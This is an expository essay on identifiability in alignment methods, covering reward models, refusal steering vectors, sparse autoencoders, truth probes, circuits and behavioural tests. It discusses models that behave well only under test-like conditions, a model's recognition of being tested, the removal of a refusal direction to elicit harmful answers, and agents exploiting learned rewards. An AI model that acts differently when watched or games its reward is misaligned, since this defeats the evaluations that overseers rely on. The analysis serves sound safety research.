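# Identifiability as a hidden assumption in AI alignment methods

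## What identifiability means and what alignment methods try to recover

Identifiability is a concept from statistics. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind collected, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. If f(x | θ) is the probability distribution of the data when an unknown parameter has the value θ, the parameter is identifiable when different values of θ always give different distributions. When two values give the same distribution, no sample, however large, can distinguish them.

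AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Many alignment methods infer something hidden from something observable. Engineers collect human choices between pairs of answers and infer a score for answers. Researchers record the numbers inside a network and infer a direction that controls refusal, a list of concepts, or what the network has registered as true. Evaluators watch a model behave well in tests and infer that it is aligned. People then speak of "the" reward, "the" refusal direction or "the" features of a model, which assumes that only one answer fits the data. If several answers fit equally well, researchers can't tell from how well one fits that the others exist.

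### A device with two unknown parts

Suppose a sealed device takes an input x and shows an output y = a·b·x, where a and b are the strengths of two parts inside. An input of 1 gives 6, and an input of 2 gives 12. These readings determine the product a·b, which is 6, but not the individual values of a and b. Both (a, b) = (2, 3) and (a, b) = (1, 6) predict every reading correctly. More readings would not help, because the two pairs predict the same output for every input.

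Answers that fit the evidence equally well, no matter how much is collected, form an equivalence class. For the device, this class contains every pair whose product is 6. A quantity is partially identifiable when the data determine only which class it belongs to. Partial identification can still be very useful. The readings rule out almost every pair, including (2, 4), and the product itself is fully identifiable.

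Suppose someone now opens the device and bypasses the first part, so that only b acts. An input of 1 gives 3 if the pair was (2, 3) and 6 if it was (1, 6), so one reading distinguishes pairs that a million readings of the whole device could not. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims about the insides of language models, illustrates this with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, but a magnet does. Whether two possibilities can be distinguished therefore depends on what the investigator can do to the object.

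An assumption can also make the two strengths identifiable. If the manufacturer guarantees that they are equal and positive, the readings imply that each is √6, about 2.45. This is easier than opening the device, but the readings can't confirm the guarantee.

Whether the ambiguity does any harm depends on what the answer is for. A user who wants to predict the sealed device's output can take any pair with product 6. A mechanic who plans to replace the first part with a spare of strength 1 needs to know b, because the new output will be 3x or 6x depending on which pair is right. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) states this as a general condition. Let R\* be the true answer, f the function that turns an answer into data, and g the function that turns an answer into whatever the user wants from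 it. The ambiguity is harmless if f(R′) = f(R\*) always implies g(R′) = g(R\*), meaning that every answer that produces the same data as the true one also gives the user the same result. The paper is about rewards, but the condition applies to other quantities too.

### Four failures that look alike

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis of the time. The analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotional content of the scenes, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from that study. It argues that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, has similar problems, including plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It also separates four failures that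 people tend to lump together as "fragility", and the device can illustrate all four.

If the device's meter is noisy, ten readings might put the product at 5.8 and another ten at 6.3. This is estimation error, the uncertainty that comes from limited data or imperfect fitting and shrinks as these improve. The paper also counts variation between repeated runs and the salmon study's failure to correct for multiple tests as estimation error, but more data do not fix the missing correction. A researcher who tests 1,000 irrelevant brain regions at the 5% level should expect about 50 false positives, whatever the size of the study.

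Next, suppose the device's output flattens out at high inputs, but the investigator still fits a straight line. Even the best line describes the device poorly, and more readings only make the estimate of its slope more precise. The paper's term for this is misspecification, and the remedy is a better family of models.

A problem is non-identifiable when incompatible answers fit equally well, as (2, 3) and (1, 6) do. The paper defines this precisely for interpretability. A researcher chooses which questions an explanation has to answer, which explanations are admissible, and how to measure error. The task is identifiable if a single admissible explanation has the lowest average error, apart from symmetries that everyone has agreed to ignore. Identifiability therefore depends on both the task and the network, so the same network can have one best explanation for one set of questions and dozens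 for another.

Finally, an investigator might measure the product correctly but report its value, 6, as the strength of the second part. The meter works, the model is right and the product is identifiable, but the report misstates what was measured. The paper's example is a researcher who shows that a simple classifier can read a concept off a network's internal numbers, then reports that the network computes the concept. Collecting more data would make such a claim more precise but not more correct.

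So more data of the same kind fix estimation error but none of the other three. In practice, these are hard to tell apart because their symptoms overlap. When two runs of a method disagree, the cause may be noise, or each run may have settled on a different member of an equivalence class. Adding data is a fair first test, since disagreement due to noise should fade and disagreement within a class should not. Agreement between runs is harder to interpret, and discussing it requires some terms.

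### Repeatable answers and true answers

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at one layer for a given input. The list has 768 numbers in the smallest version of GPT-2 and 4,096 in LLaMA 7B (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). An activation is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a direction is a vector in that space. Researchers often interpret a direction as representing a concept, so that activations further along it have more of that concept. Training starts from random values and involves other random choices. The seed is the number that fixes these choices, so changing it repeats the run with different ones.

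*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) uses this setting to separate two properties that earlier work had often treated as one. Both concern the versions of a network that reach the lowest possible training error on unlimited data, each with a function f that maps inputs to activations. The activations are statistically identifiable if, for any two such functions f and f′, there is a simple transformation h, such as a rotation, for which f = h(f′). This means that independent fits of the same method give the same answer, up to a simple transformation. The activations are structurally identifiable if every best-fitting f matches u, a true hidden factor that produced the data, after a simple transformation. Both definitions have a version that allows a small error.

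Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. If one rotation maps the first fit onto the truth and another maps the second fit onto the truth, then applying the first rotation followed by the inverse of the second maps the first fit onto the second. This combination is also a rotation, so the two fits match up to rotation. If each fit matches the truth only to within an error of δ, the two fits are at most 2δ apart after rotation. Disagreement between well-converged fits, beyond what simple transformations and the allowed error can explain, is therefore evidence that the method does not reliably recover the truth.

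A method can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Suppose an engineer sets the fitting program to assume that the two parts of the device are equally strong. Every run then returns 2.45 for each part, whatever the seed or batch of readings, even if the real strengths are 2 and 3. Nelson and colleagues give an example from ordinary statistics, in which a straight line is fitted to data that follow a curve. With enough data the fitted slope settles on one value, so the slope is statistically identifiable. But repeating the fit only recovers the straight line nearest to the curve, not the curve itself. Repeated fitting can therefore expose a bad method, but it can't show that a method is good without some independent reason to believe the assumptions.

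The word "structural" has another meaning in the study of dynamic systems. *Employing Observability Rank Conditions for Taking into Account Experimental Information a priori* traces that usage to Bellman and Åström, who asked whether a model's equations allow its parameters to be inferred from perfect, unlimited measurements. Practical identifiability concerns whether they can be inferred from noisy and scarce data. A model that is not structurally identifiable is not practically identifiable either, and *Structural and practical identifiability of contrast transport models for DCE-MRI* concludes that the quality of the data makes no difference for such a model. The distinction between structural and practical identifiability is close to the one between non-identifiability and estimation error. Nelson and colleagues use "structural" in a sense that comes from econometrics and also requires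 the answer to be the true one.

### What the methods try to recover

The methods differ in what they observe and in what they hope to find, so each depends on uniqueness in its own way.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking them to pick the better one. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the position may have changed, and the person prefers the second answer. A reward model then learns to assign a score r(x, y) to each answer y to a prompt x. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Fitting chooses the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, and a further stage trains the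 language model to produce answers that score well.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning, and so do scores of 102 and 101. Liu and colleagues therefore state that pairwise choices identify differences in reward but not its absolute level. Since people compare answers to one prompt at a time, a different constant could even be added to the scores for each prompt without changing these probabilities. This ambiguity is mild because it doesn't change the ranking of answers to any given prompt. The larger hope is that the scores capture what people value, including in answers that nobody compared.

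A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to change its behavior. A refusal direction is one whose addition or removal changes how often the model refuses requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compute candidate directions by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average activations on harmful ones. They do this at every layer and at each text position between the instruction and the model's answer. They then keep the candidate that best suppresses refusal when removed and causes refusal when added, while changing little else.

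The subtraction has only one result for a given set of prompts, so anyone who repeats the procedure on the same model gets the same vector. But this doesn't rule out other vectors that would do the same job, and the selection step starts from many candidates. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) puts two vectors in the same equivalence class if, in a linear approximation of the rest of the network, they change the output by the same amount. Joshi and colleagues, who also use refusal as their running example, say that a successful intervention supports the claim that intervening at this place changes refusal under the tested conditions. More evidence is needed to claim that the refusal mechanism has been found.

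A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned list: c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …, where the d's are the directions and nearly all of the c's are zero for any one input. The list is called the dictionary, its entries are features, and the few non-zero weights are the code. Researchers train the autoencoder to rebuild activations accurately from few entries, then inspect the texts that activate an entry and give it a name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, traces the method to decades of work on sparse coding.

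Some of the ambiguity in a dictionary is trivial. Its entries can come in any order, and doubling an entry while halving its weight changes nothing unless the method fixes the length of the entries. Apart from this, the entries are meant to be the concepts the network works with. Joshi and colleagues compare that aim with the evidence, which is that the dictionary rebuilds the training activations well with few entries at a time. A quite different dictionary might also do this.

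A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a wave of work on probes between 2016 and 2019, much of it about grammar and sentence structure. To build a probe for truth, a researcher can take statements that people have marked true or false, run the model on each, and fit a rule that predicts the mark from the activation. High accuracy on new statements shows that the activations carry information about the marks. Safety researchers want to recover what the model represents as true, especially where people don't know the answer or where the model's output differs from that representation. But on statements that people have marked correctly, "true" and "what a well-informed person would say" predict the same marks, so a probe for either property fits the training data equally well. The two properties differ only on statements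 without such marks.

A circuit is a set of components inside a network, with the connections between them, that suffices to produce some behaviour. Researchers test a candidate circuit by switching off everything outside it (ablation) and checking that the output is unchanged. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which several circuits pass this test. An input X is 0 or 1. Two inner nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Either node produces the right output with the other switched off, so the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all pass. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves {A} and {B} tied, and because the two nodes are interchangeable, no preference that treats them alike can break the tie.

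Intervening on single nodes does distinguish the circuits. When X is 0 and A is set to 1, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} predicts 0. The same intervention on B eliminates {A}, leaving only {A, B}. As with the bypassed device, distinguishing the candidates required a new kind of observation rather than more of the same. The right intervention is obvious in this toy network, but the paper concedes that finding it in a large network is the open problem.

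Inferring alignment from behaviour involves no access to activations. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats alignment as a hidden property that determines how a model acts in every possible interaction, while a test shows only a finite number of them. Two hypotheses about a model are behaviourally equivalent under a test if they give every possible record of that test the same probability. For example, the hypothesis that a model follows its developers' rules everywhere would be equivalent to the hypothesis that it follows them only under conditions like those of the test. Repeating the test can't distinguish the two, since the model would pass each time under either hypothesis. Santos-Grueiro is mainly concerned with models whose behaviour depends on a cue correlated with being tested. Regularities in how evaluators write their prompts could provide such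 a cue, and the model need not intend to deceive.

The assumption of uniqueness takes a different form for each method:

| Method | Data used | Thing sought | Uniqueness assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | People's choices between two answers to the same prompt | A score for how good any answer is | One set of scores fits the choices, apart from a constant for each prompt |
| Steering or refusal direction | Average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, and the effects of adding or removing candidates | The direction that controls the behaviour | No substantially different direction has the same effect |
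| Sparse autoencoder | Activations on a large body of text | The concepts the network works with | One dictionary rebuilds the activations this well from so few entries, apart from order and scale |
| Probe for knowledge | Activations on statements with known answers | What the model knows, including where people do not | No property other than the model's knowledge predicts the answers equally well |
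| Circuit | Outputs after researchers switch components off | The mechanism behind a behaviour | One set of components reproduces the behaviour |
| Behavioural evaluation | Responses in a finite set of tests | Alignment in every situation | Only an aligned model would respond this way |

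## What the papers that introduced the methods claim and check

Whether ambiguity matters depends on how a method's results are used. An engineer who trains a robot on an inferred reward needs only good behaviour, which several different rewards may produce, but an auditor who reports that a model knows its answer is false needs to be right about the model. The papers that introduced these methods claim both that the results are useful and that they are correct, sometimes side by side, but most of their tests measure usefulness.

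### Rewards inferred from choices

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents on tasks whose reward is hard to write down, such as a simulated robot's backflip. They showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They treated reward as a "latent factor" behind the answers. In their model, each step in a clip has a reward, and the difference between the two clips' totals determines the probability of each choice, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

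As with scores for answers, the choices don't determine the zero point of the rewards. Christiano and colleagues wrote that "the position of the rewards is underdetermined by our learning problem", and they rescaled the rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread. Setting the zero point by convention isn't always harmless, because an agent that can end a task early has a reason to continue if every step is worth +1 and to stop if every step is worth −1.

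They also fitted several reward models to different random samples of the comparisons. They could have used these models to test repeatability, but instead they averaged the models' predictions and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks, choosing questions this way made performance worse.

The main test was how well the trained agents performed on tasks with a known reward, including eight in simulated robotics. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback was enough for most of the tasks. On some, agents trained on human choices outperformed agents trained on the real reward. The researchers suggest this may be because human feedback gave more helpful guidance along the way. If so, the learned reward was useful partly because it differed from the real one. Their claim depends on the learned reward training agents well, and they didn't assume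 that a reward fitted to old comparisons would keep doing so. They kept collecting comparisons during training and found that this stopped agents from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

Five years later OpenAI used the same approach to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a language model that follows instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had about 40 contractors rank four to nine answers to each prompt, and fitted a reward model to every pair in each ranking. They acknowledged that the fit "is invariant to shifts in reward" and added a constant that gave human-written answers an average score of zero. Rewards can still shift by a different amount for each prompt, but these shifts are harmless.

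The paper's closest experiment to a uniqueness test split labellers into five groups. The researchers trained reward models on four groups at a time, using three seeds, and tested them on the group left out. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by labellers in the left-out group, compared with 72.4% for labellers they had been trained on. This is good evidence that the scores carry over to other people, at least those hired for the same work, but it doesn't show that the reward models agree with one another. Two models that each predict 70% of choices correctly could disagree on 0% to 60% of comparisons, depending on how much their errors overlap.

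Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and not with human values in general. Their main evidence was that labellers preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. During training, they penalised the model for moving far from its starting point, to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. This penalty makes sense if the reward model's scores are less reliable for answers unlike those that people ranked.

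### One direction, or the only direction

The title *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* could mean that a single direction is enough to control refusal, or that only one direction does so. Experiments by Arditi and colleagues support the first reading. In 13 open chat models, removing the chosen direction reduced refusals among 100 harmful requests, and adding it caused refusals among 100 harmless ones. They concluded that the direction is "both necessary and sufficient for refusal".

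Several directions can be necessary and sufficient in this sense. Suppose a toy model has activations with two coordinates and refuses whenever their sum exceeds 1.5. Harmful requests produce (1, 1) and harmless ones (0, 0). Setting the first coordinate to zero on a harmful request reduces the sum to 1, so the model complies. Adding 2 to the first coordinate on a harmless request makes the model refuse. The second coordinate, which is at right angles to the first, passes the same two tests. The difference between the averages, (1, 1), also passes them, and is the direction the method of Arditi and colleagues would compute.

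The paper's own results also limit its claim that the direction is necessary for refusal. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, Llama-2 70B with the direction removed gave harmful answers 62.9% of the time without its default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 4.4% of the time with it. Qwen 7B gave them about 75% of the time or more in both cases. So in at least one model, something other than the chosen direction seems able to sustain refusal.

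It is also unclear what the direction represents. Earlier researchers had used similar pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to find what they called a representation of harmfulness, which they considered distinct from refusal. Arditi and colleagues say that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or might not match any concept people have a word for. They describe the paper as "more of an existence proof" than a study of the best way to extract a direction. An existence proof doesn't require the direction to be unique, and the main text tests only the candidate they selected. Later work supports their caution. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, although steering with them has similar effects.

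Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, applied the same kind of subtraction to character traits, including sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Their automated procedure takes a written description of a trait and generates instructions that encourage or discourage it. It then subtracts the average activations on responses without the trait from the average on responses with it. They used the resulting vectors to monitor a trait, to strengthen or suppress it, and to predict which training data would change it. These uses can all work even if other vectors would work equally well. Uniqueness matters when someone takes a low reading as evidence that a trait is absent, because the model might express the trait through a direction that nobody is measuring.

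### Dictionaries of different sizes

Research on sparse autoencoders addressed uniqueness more openly. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) fitted dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They conjectured that "some idealized set of features" exists, which the method would return if the dictionary size were unlimited, and this is a claim about a unique target. Yet they took "an agnostic position" on whether networks are really made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They also allowed that the question of the correct number of features may have no answer.

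As a check, they then trained a second language model that differed from the first only in its random seed, and fitted a dictionary of the same size to each. For each of the 4,096 features in the first dictionary, they found the feature in the second whose activity correlated most strongly with its own across a large body of text. The median correlation was 0.72, and a feature for Arabic script reached 0.91. When they matched individual neurons in the same way, the median was 0.46.

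This is encouraging, but it isn't a clean test of whether one network has one dictionary. Bricken and colleagues point out that the network and the dictionary both changed between runs, so a poor match could come from either. Each feature also had thousands of possible partners while each neuron had only 512, which gives features some advantage in finding a close match. Half of the features had no partner above 0.72.

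A replication by Neel Nanda, summarised alongside the paper, shows that agreement between runs is hard to interpret. More than half of the features in Nanda's autoencoder were active extremely rarely, and nearly all of these responded to the same direction. The direction reappeared with other seeds, which suggested to Nanda that it was a fact about the model, but he could not work out what it meant. When he trained an autoencoder to avoid that direction, a similar cluster formed around a new one. Agreement across seeds is therefore weaker evidence about the model, because the method itself may tend to produce such clusters.

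Changing the size of the dictionary changed the features. With 512 entries, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. With 4,096, they found three, one for letters, one for digits and one for strings that encode readable text. As the dictionary grew, features sometimes merged as well as split, so larger dictionaries don't simply divide broad features into narrower ones.

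The fitting procedure can also determine which description is selected. The larger dictionaries contained hundreds of features for the word "the" in particular contexts, such as physics or mathematics. Another dictionary could instead combine one entry for "the" with another for physics, but that takes two active entries instead of one, so a method that rewards sparse codes favors the single combined feature. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that their penalty might favor combined features too strongly, although they suspected that the network does use them to some extent. The preference for sparsity is an assumption that helps to select a description, and the quality of the fit can't confirm it.

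In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was then selling. They presented it as the natural choice "if one believes" two hypotheses, that networks represent concepts as directions and that they represent more concepts than they have dimensions. They had no "gold-standard method" for judging a dictionary, so they relied on the training loss, which combines reconstruction error with a penalty on active features. They had little confidence that this was the best measure.

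*Scaling Monosemanticity* compares three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. In the 2026 reissue, a single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also have a group of earthquake features with no apparent counterpart in the smallest. Even the largest has features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model can list all of them.

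The researchers found that a concept has about an even chance of getting its own feature once its frequency in the training text reaches roughly one divided by the number of working features. By this rough rule, finding a dedicated feature for something mentioned once in a billion words or word fragments would take about a billion working features. A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, which it may represent through a combination of broader features.

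Interventions gave strong evidence that the features the researchers did find influence the model. When they held a Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. A feature can have this kind of effect even if the dictionary isn't unique. In discussing features for lying and power-seeking, Templeton and colleagues also warned that knowing about lies differs from telling them. An outside commentary, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, notes that the report measures how often a feature's supposed concept is present when the feature is active, but that a safety team also needs to know how likely the method is to find an important feature.

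### Knowledge without labels

Ouyang and colleagues wanted InstructGPT to be honest, but they could not compare its statements with its beliefs, so they measured whether the statements were true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find the beliefs themselves. Their method, contrast-consistent search, records the model's activations for each answer to a yes–no question. It then looks for a direction along which the two answers receive confident, opposite truth values, and it does this without being given the correct answers.

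"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" addresses uniqueness in one sentence, where it claims that truth has consistency properties that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". If many other features satisfied them, the method could return one of those instead of truth. The paper's stated aim is to discover what models know, as distinct from what they say, so this method needs a unique target more than any of the others.

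A rule that swaps true and false everywhere is just as consistent as the correct one, so the method divides answers into two groups without identifying the true one. Burns and colleagues calculated their accuracy figures using whichever labelling scored better. They also describe a way, in principle, to identify the true group. If two statements come from different groups, one is true and the other is false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The group that contains this combined statement is therefore the false one. This works only if the model evaluates such combinations correctly, and it would not distinguish the truth from the opinions of a person who is consistent.

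The researchers asked in what sense they had found truth, and ran several checks. Across five models and ten sets of questions, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a classifier trained on correct labels. A classifier trained without labels on product reviews alone averaged 71.8% on the other tasks. This is evidence against the method having merely learned a quirk of one set of questions, but not against it having learned something other than truth that also carries over between tasks.

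They also tried to separate knowledge from output by putting absurd answers at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy on the same model held up at 83.8%. This is the right sort of test because it changes the model's output while, the researchers hoped, leaving its knowledge intact. But correct answers at the start of the prompt had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than the false statements. The method also held up less well when applied to a later part of the same network, where its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

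The researchers ran each search from ten random starting points and kept the run that best satisfied the consistency conditions. They could also have compared the ten classifiers to see whether equally consistent runs gave the same answers, but they did not. They compared the method with two simpler ones, which reached about 70% accuracy by looking for the most prominent difference between the paired answers, and interpreted this as evidence that truth is a prominent feature in these models. If so, some of the accuracy credited to consistency may come from prominence, and the method could fail where something else is more prominent. All the questions had known answers, and none of the tests involved a model that was lying.

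### Use in safety assessments

Laboratories have since used such directions to judge models before release. Anthropic did so with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the system card, the safety report released with the model in September 2025. The model often recognised that it was being tested and may have behaved well for that reason. Researchers suppressed internal representations associated with this recognition and repeated some of the behavioural tests. Misbehaviour increased in some cases.

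This sensible experiment gave evidence that ordinary tests could not. But its conclusion depends more on interpreting the directions correctly than a demonstration of steering does. If the suppressed directions also carried some of the model's general caution, the increase would overstate the effect of recognising a test. If other directions also carried the model's recognition of a test, suppression would be incomplete and the experiment could understate the effect. Suppressing unrelated directions for comparison would help rule out general damage to the model, but it would not rule out either of these errors.

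| Work | Main claim | Is a unique target needed? | Relevant test reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Human choices can train agents without a written reward | No, a reward that produces the desired behaviour is enough | Performance on tasks with known rewards |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Training on rankings brings answers closer to labellers' preferences | No, but scores must hold up on the answers that training produces | Accuracy of reward models on labellers left out of training |
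| Arditi and colleagues | One direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal | Not for existence, but yes for a claim to have found the only such direction | Removal and addition of the selected direction in 13 models |
| Chen and colleagues | A vector can monitor and control a trait | Not for control, but yes if a low reading is to show that the trait is absent | Steering and prediction of changes in the trait |
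| Bricken and colleagues | A dictionary gives interpretable features, perhaps approximating an ideal set | Not for interpretability, but yes for the ideal set | Matching across two networks with different seeds, and several dictionary sizes |
| Templeton and colleagues | The method finds interpretable features in a large commercial model | Not for finding features, but yes for a complete list of the model's concepts | Three dictionary sizes, and interventions on features |
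| Burns and colleagues | Consistency can reveal what a model knows | Yes | Transfer between tasks and misleading prompts, but only the best of ten runs kept |

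## Proofs about rewards inferred from choices and behaviour

The tests in the methods' own papers used limited data. Researchers have also proved what unlimited data would determine about rewards. Each proof assumes some link between what people want and what they choose, and its result depends heavily on that assumption.

### Scores for answers to a prompt

The Bradley–Terry model predicts a choice between two answers by applying the logistic function to the difference in their scores, so adding a constant c(x) to every score for a prompt x does not change its predictions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that the zero level of a reward is therefore arbitrary for each prompt.

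Adding c(x) is harmless when ranking answers to one prompt or training a model to answer it, because every answer to that prompt gains the same amount. It can matter when someone compares scores across prompts. Suppose two answers to a cooking question score 3 and 1, and two answers to a medical question score 2 and 0. Adding 4 to both medical scores makes them 6 and 4, and the better answer in each pair still wins 88% of the time. But a developer who keeps only answers that score above 2.5 would keep neither medical answer before the change and both after it.

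In practice, one neural network scores the answers to all prompts, so its design and training determine each prompt's offset, but people's choices don't show whether those offsets are right. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to learn how strongly people prefer an answer, notes that scores can be compared only between items or features connected by similar comparisons in the training data.

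Judgments of single answers can supply the missing information. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model in which opinions vary more about some answers than others. This adds an ambiguity of scale, because doubling every reward and every spread of opinion leaves the choices unchanged. The paper resolves the ambiguity by labelling whether each answer clears each of two fixed quality thresholds. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer clears the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time, its average reward and its spread must both be 1.

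Data can also contradict the Bradley–Terry model. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, both differences in reward are about 1, so A should beat C 88% of the time. When people's choices don't match such predictions, no rewards fit them exactly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that fitting the model then returns the rewards whose predictions come closest to the real choices, giving more weight to pairs that are compared more often. So two teams could ask the same people about the same answers and get different rewards, even from unlimited data, if they differed in how often they compared each pair.

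Pukdee and colleagues also found a way to make the model fit by design. Developers can draw the preferred answers from one source and the rejected answers, independently, from another. The score is then log(p₊/p₋), where p₊ is the probability that the preferred source produces the answer and p₋ is the probability that the rejected source does. If the preferred source uses bullet points nine times as often as the other, bullet points add about 2.2 to the score, other things being equal, whether or not anyone likes them. Every run with enough data would return this score, up to a constant, so it is statistically identifiable. But it measures how the two sources differ, so it matches what people value only if the sources differ in that respect alone.

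Comparisons between two answers also may not reveal how people's preferences differ. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Each answer then beats each of the others half the time. The same is true if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. If each person makes only one comparison, no number of comparisons can distinguish these populations, although everyone's second choice is B in the first and A in the second. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying such a mixture requires rankings of at least three answers. Ouyang and colleagues collected such rankings for InstructGPT but fitted their reward model to pairs, which discards this information.

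### Rewards for sequences of actions

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, such as the routes a driver takes. Here, each step in which action a leads from state s to state s′ has a reward R(s, a, s′). The agent wants a high total over the whole sequence of steps, and a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, for some discount rate γ below 1. Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to the reward could never be detected from different kinds of data.

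The best-known change is potential shaping. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, with zero for final states, and let

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose γ is 0.9, a commuter travels from home to a bridge to the office, and Φ is 10 at the bridge and 0 elsewhere. The step onto the bridge gains 0.9 × 10 = 9. The step off it loses 10, which is discounted to 9 because it comes one step later, so the total for the journey is unchanged. In general, all the Φ terms cancel except the one for the starting state. All routes from the same start therefore shift by the same amount, so the best route remains the best.

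A second change, redistribution over next states, alters what the individual outcomes of an action pay while keeping the action's average reward the same. Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same number. Skalse and colleagues proved which of these changes remain possible with unlimited data:

| Data | What remains open | Enough to find the best behaviour in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
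| Complete behaviour of a perfect expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| Complete behaviour of an expert who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy choices between whole sequences | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach | Yes |
| Noisy choices between fragments of any length | Only rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
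| Noiseless choices between fragments | Positive scaling, rewards for impossible steps and, in some environments, other changes that preserve order | Not always, if outcomes depend on chance |

Noisy choices reveal more than noiseless ones. In these models people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so the rate of mistakes measures the difference in value. A person who always picks the better option reveals only which one is better. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where knowing the order of the outcomes isn't enough. A gamble pays 11 or −10 with equal chances, and refusing it pays 0, so on average the gamble is worth 0.5. If winning paid 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5. In both cases a person who compares outcomes prefers winning to refusing and refusing to losing, so an agent can't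 learn from noiseless choices whether to gamble.

The extra information from noise is only as reliable as the model of the noise. If tired people make more mistakes, the fitted reward will make them appear to care less about the difference between the options. Skalse and colleagues warn that their results depend on the exact form assumed for the noise, and that real demonstrations rarely follow it. Still, if the model is roughly right, most of the ambiguity about the reward is harmless when the goal is good behaviour in the environment where the data came from.

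### The same reward in a changed environment

Suppose an action leads to one of two states with probability 0.5 each. Under one reward function both states give a reward of 1, and under another the first gives 2 and the second gives 0. A safe alternative gives 0.6 under both. The action has an expected reward of 1 under either function, so a perfect expert always takes it, and a noisy expert takes it with probability σ(1 − 0.6) ≈ 0.6. Because the expert behaves the same way under both reward functions, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them.

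If the probability of the first state falls to 0.1, the action is still worth 1 under the first reward but only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 under the second, so the second reward now favours the safe alternative. This change occurs once the probability drops below 0.3. Until then, an agent that had learned the wrong reward would have behaved perfectly.

Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. Wherever a new environment changes the probabilities of an action's outcomes, a reward that fits all the old data can give that action any average value there. This could affect a robot that learns its reward in a simulator and then works in the real world, where those probabilities differ slightly. The proof requires rewards that depend on the next state. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, redistribution is impossible, but the example above still works if the two states give their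 rewards one step later.

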